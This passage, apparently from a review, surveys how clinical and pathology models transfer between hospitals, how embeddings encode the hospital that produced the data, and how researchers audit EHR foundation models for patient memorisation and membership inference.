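In 2024, Lasko and colleagues knew of no implementation of the full strategy. Two years later, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues still listed training methods that distinguish shared physiology from institutional habits as future work. For now, separating the two seems feasible for a handful of conditions with a trustworthy measurement, like the seven in the SickKids comparison, but not for a whole record.

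The best objection, which Lasko and colleagues raise themselves, is that if every site must train its own process model, it could just as well fine-tune one shared model on its own data. They concede that this "can be quite practical and effective". They prefer two models mainly for a scientific reason, because the disease model would hold knowledge that any hospital could use and the process model would show how care works at each site. A hospital that mainly wants accurate predictions has little reason to wait for separate models.

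### Remedies tested on ordinary predictors

Three studies tried simpler remedies. All of them used ordinary predictors built for one outcome, without a shared embedding.

Kiser and colleagues trained models at the University of Utah to detect postoperative infections from records of the 30 days after surgery, then applied them at Intermountain, another Utah health system. Trained reviewers at both systems had identified the infections by reading charts, so the outcomes did not depend on codes. Of the 9,559 data elements in the training set, 4,284 (45%) did not occur at Intermountain. The researchers grouped diagnoses, drugs and tests into broader categories, which left 805 elements, all of them present at both systems. The table gives the AUROCs.

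| Infection | Ungrouped, Utah | Ungrouped, Intermountain | Grouped, Utah | Grouped, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Kiser and colleagues report that grouping reduced the drop in AUROC by 51% on average, though the results varied widely by condition. The improvement for pneumonia was very large, but Utah had only 44 cases, about 13 of them in its test set. For sepsis, the grouped model did slightly worse at Intermountain than the ungrouped one, and its AUROC dropped less only because it had started lower. The surgical site result is the most convincing, with 291 cases at Utah and 761 at Intermountain. Some of the benefit may come from merging the two ICD versions, since the records run from 2014 to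 2017.

Grouping codes helps when two hospitals use different codes for the same condition, but it cannot help when one of them enters no code. Guo, Morse and colleagues had in effect already grouped the codes by accepting any relevant code for each condition, and the gap between SickKids and Stanford remained.

The second remedy was to realign a measurement. Guedalia, Lipschuetz and colleagues (2021), in *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery*, moved models between two Israeli hospitals. One input was the position of the baby's head in the mother's pelvis, which staff judge by touch on a scale from −3 to +3. Staff at Hospital A used the whole scale, while those at Hospital B mostly stayed between −2 and +2. At Hospital A, the local model scored 0.84 and Hospital B's model scored 0.77. Hospital B's model improved to 0.82 after the researchers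 aligned the two hospitals' distributions of head position at each stage of cervical dilation.

Hospital A's model needed no such help at Hospital B, where it scored 0.86. A local model trained on 25,000 of Hospital B's births scored 0.83, so borrowing the model was worthwhile for a smaller hospital. But Guedalia and colleagues could find the mismatch because they had both hospitals' data. Alignment also assumes that the babies are in the same positions at both hospitals and only the recording differs. If the positions really differed, alignment would erase that difference.

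Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, had the least success. They trained a model on an older release of the Boston data to predict average blood pressure during intensive care, then tested it on eICU, which covers more than 200 American hospitals. To rule out mismatched definitions, they used only 16 inputs that both datasets defined identically, such as age, heart rate and sodium. R² fell from 0.214 on the Boston data to −0.115 on eICU, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

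Identical definitions were evidently not enough, although this is a weak test of the remedies because the model performed poorly even in Boston and the outside sample had only 1,060 patients. Azam and Singh also report that recalibration barely helped, but they fitted it to Boston patients, so it could not have reflected the new hospitals. A target site would recalibrate on its own patients.

### Tests on embeddings

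Grouping codes has helped embeddings less so far. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, gave models the broader categories of each diagnosis along with its code. They pre-trained on MIMIC-IV, froze the encoder and trained heads on eICU to predict a return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.587 in a design that linked related codes in a graph, and the best result was 0.571 in one that added the categories to each token. These models used only diagnosis codes, and all the scores are too low to be useful to a hospital.

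In the *PORTER* test that swapped OMOP's event names for SickKids' own, Guo, Vettese and colleagues also measured the distance between each pair of patients' embeddings under each set of names. The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of only 0.61, though nothing about the patients had changed. A similar experiment, which none of these studies tried, could isolate the effect of coding habits by randomly deleting most of the codes for one condition from a hospital's records and measuring how much the predictions change.

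Burkhart, Solo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of embeddings with ordinary predictors. They used 122,251 intensive-care admissions at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to predict 12 outcomes from the first 24 hours of each stay. Clinical experts had already mapped all three datasets to one format. When the models were moved to another hospital, average AUROC fell by 0.025 for the embeddings and 0.079 for gradient boosting.

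However, the comparison looks uneven, because Burkhart, Solo and colleagues seem to have trained the heads on each target hospital's own patients, whereas the boosted models were trained entirely elsewhere. A hospital with enough labelled patients to train heads could also train its own boosted model. Locally trained boosted models averaged 0.793, compared with 0.785 for borrowed embeddings. Borrowing mainly helped hospitals with little data, and models pre-trained locally matched the borrowed ones after roughly 3,000 admissions.

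## Pathology models that encode which hospital made the slide

Tissue slides allow a cleaner test of how much an embedding reflects the hospital than coded records do, because a laboratory can scan the same slice of tissue on several machines. The hospital's influence is hard to measure in coded records because nobody can send the same patient through two hospitals and compare the results.

Software cuts each scanned slide into small square patches, and a pathology foundation model turns every patch into an embedding. As with record models, users then train a head for a task such as detecting cancer.

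### Where the signature comes from

Before anyone scans a slide, the laboratory preserves, slices and stains the tissue, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn it purple and pink. Laboratories use different recipes and staining fluids, and scanners differ in optics, resolution and image compression. A model that learns whatever recurs in its training images will pick up these differences along with the biology. Hospitals also treat different patients. A cancer centre may receive more advanced tumours, so some of the differences between its slides and those of other hospitals reflect real disease.

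In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used a public model called Phikon-v2 to embed lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Embeddings from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner overlapped, while those from the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed separate groups. Clusters in the embeddings partly matched the hospitals (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but matched the presence of cancer no better than chance (0.00).

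### Ten public models tested on 2,000 patches

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They used slides of five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) from five centres that had contributed to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. Twenty of the 25 combinations of cancer and centre were available. They drew 10 slides from each combination and 10 patches from each slide.

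They then trained logistic regressions on the embeddings to predict either the cancer type or the centre. Always guessing the most common answer would give 25% accuracy in both cases. The table also shows their robustness index, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy, cancer type | Accuracy, centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.786 | 0.957 | 1.2 |
| UNI2-h | 0.754 | 0.960 | 0.93 |
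| Virchow | 0.727 | 0.932 | 0.93 |
| UNI | 0.713 | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Phikon | 0.829 | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.830 | 0.993 | 0.74 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.767 | 0.948 | under 1 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.711 | 0.934 | under 1 |
| Hibou-B | 0.689 | 0.933 | under 1 |
| EXAONEPath | 0.808 | 0.987 | under 1 |

All ten models made the centre easier to predict than the cancer type. An eleventh, much smaller model, built to resist staining differences, revealed the centre less often (0.692) but was far worse at predicting cancer type (0.486).

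The robustness index measures which of the two does more to organise the embeddings. For every patch, de Jong and colleagues find the 50 nearest patches and compute

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Take a breast patch from centre A, and suppose its five nearest neighbours are breast from A, colon from A, breast from B, stomach from A and breast from A. Three share its cancer type and four share its centre, so R = 3/4 = 0.75.

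An embedding of pure noise would have an index of about 1 on this dataset, because cancer types and centres are equally easy to match by chance. The maximum is about 4, because even if all of a patch's neighbours had the same cancer, a quarter of them would share its centre by chance. According to the paper, however, an ideal model's index would approach infinity. Virchow2's index of 1.2 is therefore modest. Its centre accuracy of 0.957 is also higher than that of several models with a lower index, so a high index does not mean that the hospital cannot be identified.

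Classification errors were also linked to the centres. For breast and colon cancer, which had slides from all five centres, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours of misclassified patches came from. If the centre were irrelevant, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and it was over 95% for Phikon-v2's closest misleading neighbours.

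This analysis used a classifier that takes a vote among neighbours. A trained head could in principle ignore the parts of the embedding that encode the centre. Logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches, but this is weaker evidence because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

### Learning the hospital in place of the disease

A hospital signature becomes dangerous when the hospital is linked to the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a head on 1,000 slides from two hospitals (the counts are invented):

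| | Cancer | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 |

A head that recognises only the hospital, and labels every slide from Hospital A cancer and every slide from Hospital B benign, is right for 900 of the 1,000 slides. It will also score about 90% on a random held-out sample, because hospital and diagnosis are linked in the same way there, but it misses every cancer at Hospital B. If each hospital later sees equal numbers of cancer and benign cases, the head's accuracy falls to 50%. If the link between hospital and diagnosis reverses, it falls to 10%. Machine-learning researchers call relying on this kind of link shortcut learning.

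Real heads can use both signals. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested how heavily they rely on the hospital, using six frozen models and four sets of slides, each from two centres. The study kept the number of training slides fixed and strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in steps, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The invented table scores 0.8 on this scale. The test slides had no such link. Across models and datasets, accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, although two models trained on images paired with text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer.

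In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on lymph nodes. In the most extreme version, all 3,200 normal training patches came from one Dutch hospital and all 3,200 tumour patches from another, and the test set swapped the hospitals. The AUROC of heads on standard models dropped to nearly zero, which means that they ranked almost every normal patch as more suspicious than almost every tumour patch. This is a worst case, because hospital and diagnosis matched perfectly in training and the head could not learn from the labels which difference mattered. Few real datasets are that lopsided, but data on a rare cancer that only one hospital treats could come close.

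### Correcting the colours or the embeddings

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a reference. Zhang and colleagues applied a common version to six models and tested them on lung slides from hospitals left out of training. AUROC rose by 0.011 to 0.032 for four models and fell slightly for the other two. The method also helped in the reversed lymph-node test but did not solve the problem, which makes sense because recolouring cannot undo differences in sharpness or tissue processing.

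Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the hospital, lowered the scores of four of the six models on the same lung test.

Batch correction adjusts the embeddings themselves. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each centre shifts and rescales their values and removes that effect. Carretero and colleagues found that it lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. It often raised the measure on lymph nodes, by up to 7.8 points, but nearly always lowered it on breast cancer, by up to 8.5.

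The invented table shows how a correction can go wrong. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue, with no hospital effect. Its average is 0.9 at Hospital A and 0.1 at Hospital B. If a developer subtracts each hospital's average, a cancer at A becomes 0.1 and a benign slide at B becomes −0.1, so a number that separated them perfectly now barely differs between them. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but that is difficult when they are correlated with hospital. De Jong and colleagues had predicted this difficulty and doubted that anyone could remove the centre's effect afterwards without bias.

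*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate-cancer benchmark, cites Kömen and colleagues' evaluation of 20 models, in which performance still dropped between centres when stain normalisation was combined with batch correction.

### Retraining the model

Developers can also change the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which uses a public set of tissue samples that researchers stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under two staining or scanning conditions and pushes apart those of different spots. Because the matched images show the same tissue or a neighbouring slice, the differences the model learns to ignore are mostly technical.

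Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models for the same purpose. They released two of them but did not disclose the fine-tuning recipe, so a hospital cannot apply it to another model.

Both teams report a newer robustness index, which counts only informative neighbours. These have either the same tissue class and come from another centre (SO), or a different class and come from the same centre (OS). The index is SO / (SO + OS) and ranges from 0 to 1. In the breast example above, one neighbour is SO and two are OS, so the new index is 0.33, while the old one was 0.75. Scores on the two indices are not comparable. The table gives the new index, averaged over three datasets.

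| Model | As released | Fine-tuned by Filiot and colleagues | Fine-tuned with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

These are the largest gains of any remedy, and most other abilities also improved slightly. SPECTRA raised the average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks for all seven models tested. The gains on the index are somewhat overstated, because SPECTRA also used the index to decide when to stop training.

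After fine-tuning, calibration error rose for four of SPECTRA's seven models. On one cancer-classification task built from TCGA slides, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for a contributing site belongs to a single type of cancer, so the original models may have scored well partly by recognising the site. Fine-tuning may equally have removed useful biological information, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does not establish which explanation is correct.

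An easier option is to vary the slides used to train the head. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different staining.

### Describing the slide in words

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed passing the image through language. Their method, GLMP, works as follows:

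1. Virchow2 sorts a slide's patches into ten groups of similar tissue.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, receives 25 patches from each group and describes the cells and tissue structure, with instructions to leave out technical features such as staining.
3. A text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers.
4. Each patch's embedding is a weighted average of the ten lists, according to how closely the patch resembles each group.

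A classifier using GLMP's embeddings could identify which of two hospitals had made a lymph-node slide only 62% of the time, compared with more than 99% for every pathology model tested. When the researchers also asked Gemini to describe staining and scanner artefacts, the figure rose to 73%, which supports their view that the original instructions filter out the hospital's signature.

GLMP had the highest AUROC on lung slides from unseen hospitals (0.891, against 0.881 for H-optimus-1), and it lost no accuracy in the reversed lymph-node test. But it did worse than the pathology models on the ordinary lymph-node test (0.971, against 0.993 for Virchow2), and worse than most of them on lung slides from familiar hospitals. A few sentences per group cannot capture every visual detail. The lung results rest on only 30 slides. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a weaker version cut accuracy on lymph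 nodes from 0.91 to 0.74.

### Current models, patch by patch

The broadest recent comparison is Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, which covers 20 patch-level models. They point out that the newer index ignores any patch with no informative neighbour nearby. On 20,400 lymph-node patches, between 54% and 90% dropped out, depending on the model. Their alternative scores every patch:

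margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from other hospitals, and d_OS is its average distance to the five nearest patches of a different class from the same hospital. A positive margin means that tissue class affects the representation more than the hospital does.

Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median margin, 0.20, meaning the typical patch was 1.5 times as far from the wrong tissue as from the right one. Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive median. The hospital's influence still matched or exceeded that of biology for 9% of patches in GenBio-PathFM, the lowest share of any model, and for 99% in Hibou-L. The hospital could be predicted from the representations of all 20 models, with accuracies from 0.91 to 1.00.

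When Grisi and colleagues trained heads on data with an artificial link between hospital and diagnosis, models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets). The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) at hospitals absent from training.

### When the signature is harmless

An embedding can reveal the hospital almost perfectly and still support classifiers that work well at another hospital. In the lymph-node data of Zhang and colleagues, Virchow2's embeddings identified the hospital 99.98% of the time. Classifiers trained on them had an AUROC of 0.994 when the training slides came from both hospitals and 0.993 when they were trained at one hospital and tested at the other. On lung slides, where tumours were harder to recognise, the same change in training lowered Virchow2's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.855.

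Sharing an encoder is safest when the receiving hospital freezes it and trains a head only on its own slides. Those slides all have much the same signature, so the head cannot use it to separate sick patients from healthy ones. This protection fails if the signature varies within the hospital, for example if other laboratories prepared the slides of suspected cancers, or if the hospital changes scanners after training.

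The risk is greatest when a developer pools slides from hospitals with different proportions of cancer cases and sends the trained prediction head to another hospital. Even when the proportions are the same, a new scanner can shift the predicted risks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study by Thiringer and colleagues in which scanning the same slides on different devices changed the calibration of the predictions, although the AUROC barely changed. A fixed risk threshold for ordering further tests would then select different patients depending on the scanner.

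Coded records probably contain hospital signatures too, because hospitals record the same conditions differently. The Boston-trained outlier detector flagged many Chicago patients, which also suggests this, but differences between the patients could explain much of that result. A direct test would train a classifier to predict the hospital from the embeddings of comparable patients, then vary the link between hospital and outcome as the pathology studies did. Until someone does this, we can't infer the size of the effect in coded records from the accuracies above 90% for slides. A hospital signature also doesn't imply that a model has memorised individual patients; memorisation requires a different kind of test.

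## Testing whether models of coded records memorise patients

Memorisation means that a model retains facts about particular patients in its training data that general medical patterns do not explain. Someone who can query the model or has its weights might recover these facts.

Testing for memorisation is difficult because a correct guess about a patient may be ordinary medical inference. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, use tuberculosis as an example. A good model should predict it for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. But if a model predicts it for a 36-year-old whose record shows only high blood pressure and knee pain, and that person's training record did include tuberculosis, the model has probably memorised the patient. The prediction is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to work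 out whether it came from inference or memorisation.

Two teams have tried to find out whether models trained on MIMIC-IV memorise patients. Both had the records, so they knew who was in the training data and could compare the model's output with what really happened. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for CLMBR-T-base because its training records are private.

### Six tests of one model

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which produces embeddings and also generates likely continuations of a patient's record. *EHRMamba* (Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues, 2024) describes its predecessor, developed by a team at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Fallahpour also worked on the audit. The auditors gave the model no information about a patient, only the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

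| Test | What the auditors measured | What counts as passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely 100 generated codes match the patient's real record | No fixed standard | The closest matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results |
| Sensitive diagnosis | Whether the generated codes include a stigmatised diagnosis left out of the prompt | The diagnosis does not appear | It appeared for some patients, more often with longer prompts |
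| Probing | Whether a small classifier can find the diagnosis in the embedding | Training it on the model's own training patients does not help | AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 |
| Membership | Whether the model's probabilities separate training patients from others | No prompt that reveals membership is unique to one person | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Whether the prediction changes when the auditors change the patient's age | Small changes in age make little difference | Similar predictions at nearby ages in the two main examples |
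| Subgroup | Whether patients with very rare codes, or aged over 85, are more exposed | Rare codes do not bring out sensitive diagnoses | Two rare diagnoses of concern, and no cases among the over-85s |

The sensitive-diagnosis test covered infections such as HIV and hepatitis C, substance abuse, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. The auditors removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

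| Diagnosis | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 10 codes | AUROC, 50 codes | Affected patients flagged, 50 codes | Flagged patients who had the diagnosis, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.672 | 0.742 | 1.8% | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.751 | 8.4% | 58% |
| Mental illness | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 11.4% | 72% |

The auditors flagged nobody when they used age alone. When they used 50 codes, the model still missed most affected patients, but most of the patients flagged for substance abuse or mental illness did have the diagnosis.

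Fifty codes is a lot for an attacker to know about a patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the auditors, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is little risk of harm if an attacker needs to know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, because someone with that much of the record hardly needs the model. This is mostly right, but people can have one part of a record without the rest. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a medication list and a referral note as examples. It proposes judging each leak by what the person asking must already know and by what the model adds.

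### Inference can explain most of the flagged cases

A doctor who had never met the patient would also guess better after reading 50 codes than after hearing only the patient's age, so the rise in AUROC from about 0.6 to about 0.75 is not evidence of memorisation. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that a correct prediction need not come from memory. In their example, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. They consider this reasonable because low counts are common in people with HIV.

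The auditors were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The auditors saw no relevant cue in the prompt and counted this as a failure that needed further investigation. But falls are a common result of heavy drinking, and about 7% of all patients in the test had a substance-abuse diagnosis. A model could plausibly go from 7% to 31% by drawing inferences from the falls, the age and the short visit.

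The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. The auditors change a detail that helps identify the patient, such as age, and keep everything else the same. If a small change makes the sensitive prediction disappear, they take this as a sign that the model memorised the patient. (The appendix gives the opposite interpretation at one point, presumably by mistake.) In their two main examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions were similar at ages close to the patient's own. The predicted likelihood of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, which the auditors describe as a pattern the model learned from the data.

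This test can wrongly flag memorisation or fail to detect it. Many diseases depend on age, so a prediction may change for medical reasons when the age is changed. A memorised prediction could also depend on an unusual combination of drugs and not on age, in which case changing the age would leave it the same. The auditors validated the test on a toy model that they had built to produce a rare digit whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. When they replaced the first digit, the rare digit's frequency fell from 100% to about 2.5%. This shows that the test works when the auditor changes the detail that triggers the memory, but with a real model nobody knows which detail that is.

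The auditors gave the model a patient's age and a code that occurred only once in the training data. The two codes that raised concern were sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Sedative dependence is a form of substance abuse and a manic episode is a mental illness, so we should expect the model to predict related diagnoses even if it had not memorised the patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that the codes strongly indicate the sensitive condition, but still regard the cases as a serious concern.

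The reassuring probing result may reflect a weak probe. Given 50 codes, the model could generate sensitive diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, so its internal state must hold a fair amount of information about them. Yet classifiers trained on its embeddings scored at most 0.57, and many scored exactly 0.500, as a classifier would if it gave every patient the same answer. The same kind of probe reached 0.934 on a toy model with a planted memory, but that memory was easy to find because it occupied a single number in the embedding.

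### Whether a patient was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. It usually works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces the method to work by Shokri and colleagues in 2017. In 2018, Yeom and colleagues linked its success to overfitting.

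Membership in the training data can be sensitive in itself. If a developer trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who confirms that a person was in the training data learns that the person had cancer. For a model trained on all of a hospital's patients, membership reveals only that the person was treated there, which is usually less harmful.

Tonekaboni and colleagues scored 10,000 records by the probability the model assigned to each record's least expected codes. This probability should be higher if the model was trained on the record. Training patients' records scored very slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the test used up to 1,024 tokens of each record.

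### Held-out patients as a control

A comparison with patients the model never trained on can separate memory from inference. A model cannot remember these held-out patients, so anything it gets right about them must come from general patterns. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference

gap = (success on training patients) − (success on held-out patients)

estimates how much memory adds. The sensitive-diagnosis test did not include this comparison.

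Fallahpour and colleagues had published a comparison of this kind for the earlier EHRMamba, to measure its forecasting. The model predicted the next token correctly 38.8% of the time for training patients and 36.2% for test patients. Over ten tokens, the figures were 20.6% and 19.9%. Some of the gap may come from differences in the records, since patients in the pre-training set had about 240 tokens each and test patients had about 345.

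In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and based their audit on comparing these patients with 28,560 held out of training. Records in both groups averaged just under 1,270 tokens. They tested the model at three points: early in training, when it predicted held-out records best, and at the end of training.

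Their first test was reconstruction. They gave the model up to 400 tokens of each record from 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, and had it fill in the next 100. More context helped in both groups. The model did better on training patients only at the two later stages and with at least 320 tokens of context, and the difference was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra correct token out of 100.

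For the second test, Stibbe and colleagues chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all diagnosed with depression. They gave the model the opening of each patient's record, using the shortest one that matched no other training patient's record and always without the depression code, and generated 20 continuations. They repeated this for patients who had no depression code anywhere in their records. The table shows how often the diagnosis appeared in the continuations when the model performed best.

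| Patients | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model produced the diagnosis more often for patients who had it (16.4%) than for those who did not (11.0%). The difference was nearly as large for held-out patients (right-hand column), so almost all of it is explained by inference from the opening of the record rather than by a leak.

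The 95% interval for the gap between training and held-out patients with depression ran from −2.6 to 1.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small leak. The researchers tested only depression, which they chose because it is common, affecting about 12% of patients. The continuations stopped after 1,000 tokens, but for about a third of the patients with depression, the code first appears later than that in the record. The model may also have retained information that such short prompts could not bring out.

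### Planting random labels

Even a comparison with held-out data leaves some doubt, because clinical facts are partly predictable, which makes a small memorisation effect hard to detect. Stibbe and colleagues therefore planted a fact, known as a canary, that no medical knowledge could predict.

1. They gave each patient a random label, A or B, so that half the patients had each.
2. They added the label to the end of the patient's record as one extra token.
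3. They trained a second model, with the same design and settings, on the labelled records of the 228,508 training patients. The held-out patients also received labels, but the model did not train on them.
4. They gave the trained model each patient's record without the label and compared its scores for A and B as the next token.

If z₁ is the model's score for the patient's real label and z₂ is its score for the other one, the probability it gives to the real label is

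p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

With equal scores, p is 50%. If the real label scores 0.2 higher, p is about 55%.

The labels are unrelated to the patients' health, so a model that has learned only medicine will do no better than a coin toss. A model that does better than that on training patients has memorised which patient had which label.

| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients |
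|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| At its best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfit on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The last row is a check on the test itself. Stibbe and colleagues trained another model on only 1,000 patients for so long that it was bound to memorise them, and the test detected this almost perfectly. Without this check, a finding of little memorisation would be much weaker evidence, because a test that cannot detect memorisation would give the same result.

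The main model had ample opportunity to memorise patients. By the point where it performed best, it had trained for 550,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or about 300 sequences per patient. The overfit model trained on about 1,280 sequences per patient and had far fewer patients to memorise.

### What 0.549 means for one person

Suppose someone has a training patient's entire record except the label and uses the model to guess the label. An AUROC of 0.549 means that if we pick one patient labelled A and one labelled B at random, the model gives the patient labelled A the higher score for A about 55% of the time.

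Out of every 100 training patients, the model gave the correct label a probability above 55% for about 13 and the wrong label a probability above 55% for about 10. For the other 77, it gave the two labels nearly equal probabilities. When the model did favour one label, that label was wrong about 42% of the time, and the person asking would not know which cases were wrong.

The model gave one label a probability above 75% for only two of the 228,508 patients, and it was right about one and wrong about the other.

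The weights retain traces of individual patients. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.547 to 0.551, above the 0.5 expected by chance. But the traces are too weak for anyone to learn a particular patient's label with confidence.

Real diagnoses may be easier to memorise than these labels, because a chronic disease may appear at every visit, while each label appears only once, at the end of the record. Stibbe and colleagues also caution that only the second model was trained on the labels, so the test does not directly measure memorisation in the original. The two models performed similarly on five clinical predictions, with average AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.815, so the original probably memorises to a similar degree.

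### Exposed patients can disappear in an average

The average AUROC for membership inference can be near 0.5, the level expected from chance, even when the model exposes a few patients almost completely. If the AUROC were 0.96 for one patient in 1,000 and 0.50 for everyone else, the average would be 0.5005.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk separately for each patient in seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given patient and about 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' confidence in their predictions for that patient:

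AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence of models that trained on the patient, m₀ and s₀ are the same for the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means for a patient were 2.0 and 0.5 and both standard deviations were 0.6 (invented numbers), the AUROC would be 0.96, so it would be easy to tell whether a model had trained on this patient. If the means were 2.0 and 1.95, the AUROC would be 0.52.

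In all seven datasets, a small group of patients was highly exposed even though the overall result was close to chance. One dataset held emergency records of 201,213 patients from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Some of these patients were still exposed when the researchers assumed an attacker knew only basic facts, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

Some groups of patients were more exposed than others. In the Boston data, patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and patients with cancer 18% more common. Groups that made up a small part of the training data tended to face more risk.

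These were classifiers trained on labelled outcomes. The Boston models, for example, predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted. Nobody has yet published the same patient-by-patient measurement for an EHR foundation model, which would take a lot of computing because it requires training many copies of the model.

The counts from the label test partly address the concern, since they would have revealed a group of patients whose labels the model predicted well, and there was no such group. But a label is only one token, and membership inference can combine weak signals from hundreds of tokens in a record. It could therefore expose a patient who appeared safe on the label test.

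It is also unclear which patients to check. Tonekaboni and colleagues looked at patients with codes that occurred only once and patients over 85, on the reasonable assumption that unusual patients are easier to memorise and identify. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues found that medical image models memorised some examples in every setting tested, but the rarest class was not the most memorised. How visually distinctive the images were also mattered. The equivalent in coded records might be a patient with an unusual combination of common codes, whom a search for rare codes would miss.

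### Stronger tests and larger models

The membership test on EHRMamba2 was relatively weak because it used only the model's own probabilities. A model can assign a record a high probability because it trained on that record or because the record is typical. Stronger tests separate these causes by training reference models, some with the record and some without, as Knolle and colleagues did.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how much reference models help when testing models trained on web text. They point out that tests without reference models often do no better than guessing. With 128 reference models per test, they achieved AUROCs between 0.547 and 0.699 on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters that had been trained on their data once. The result on EHRMamba2 therefore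 doesn't rule out a modest signal that a better test would find.

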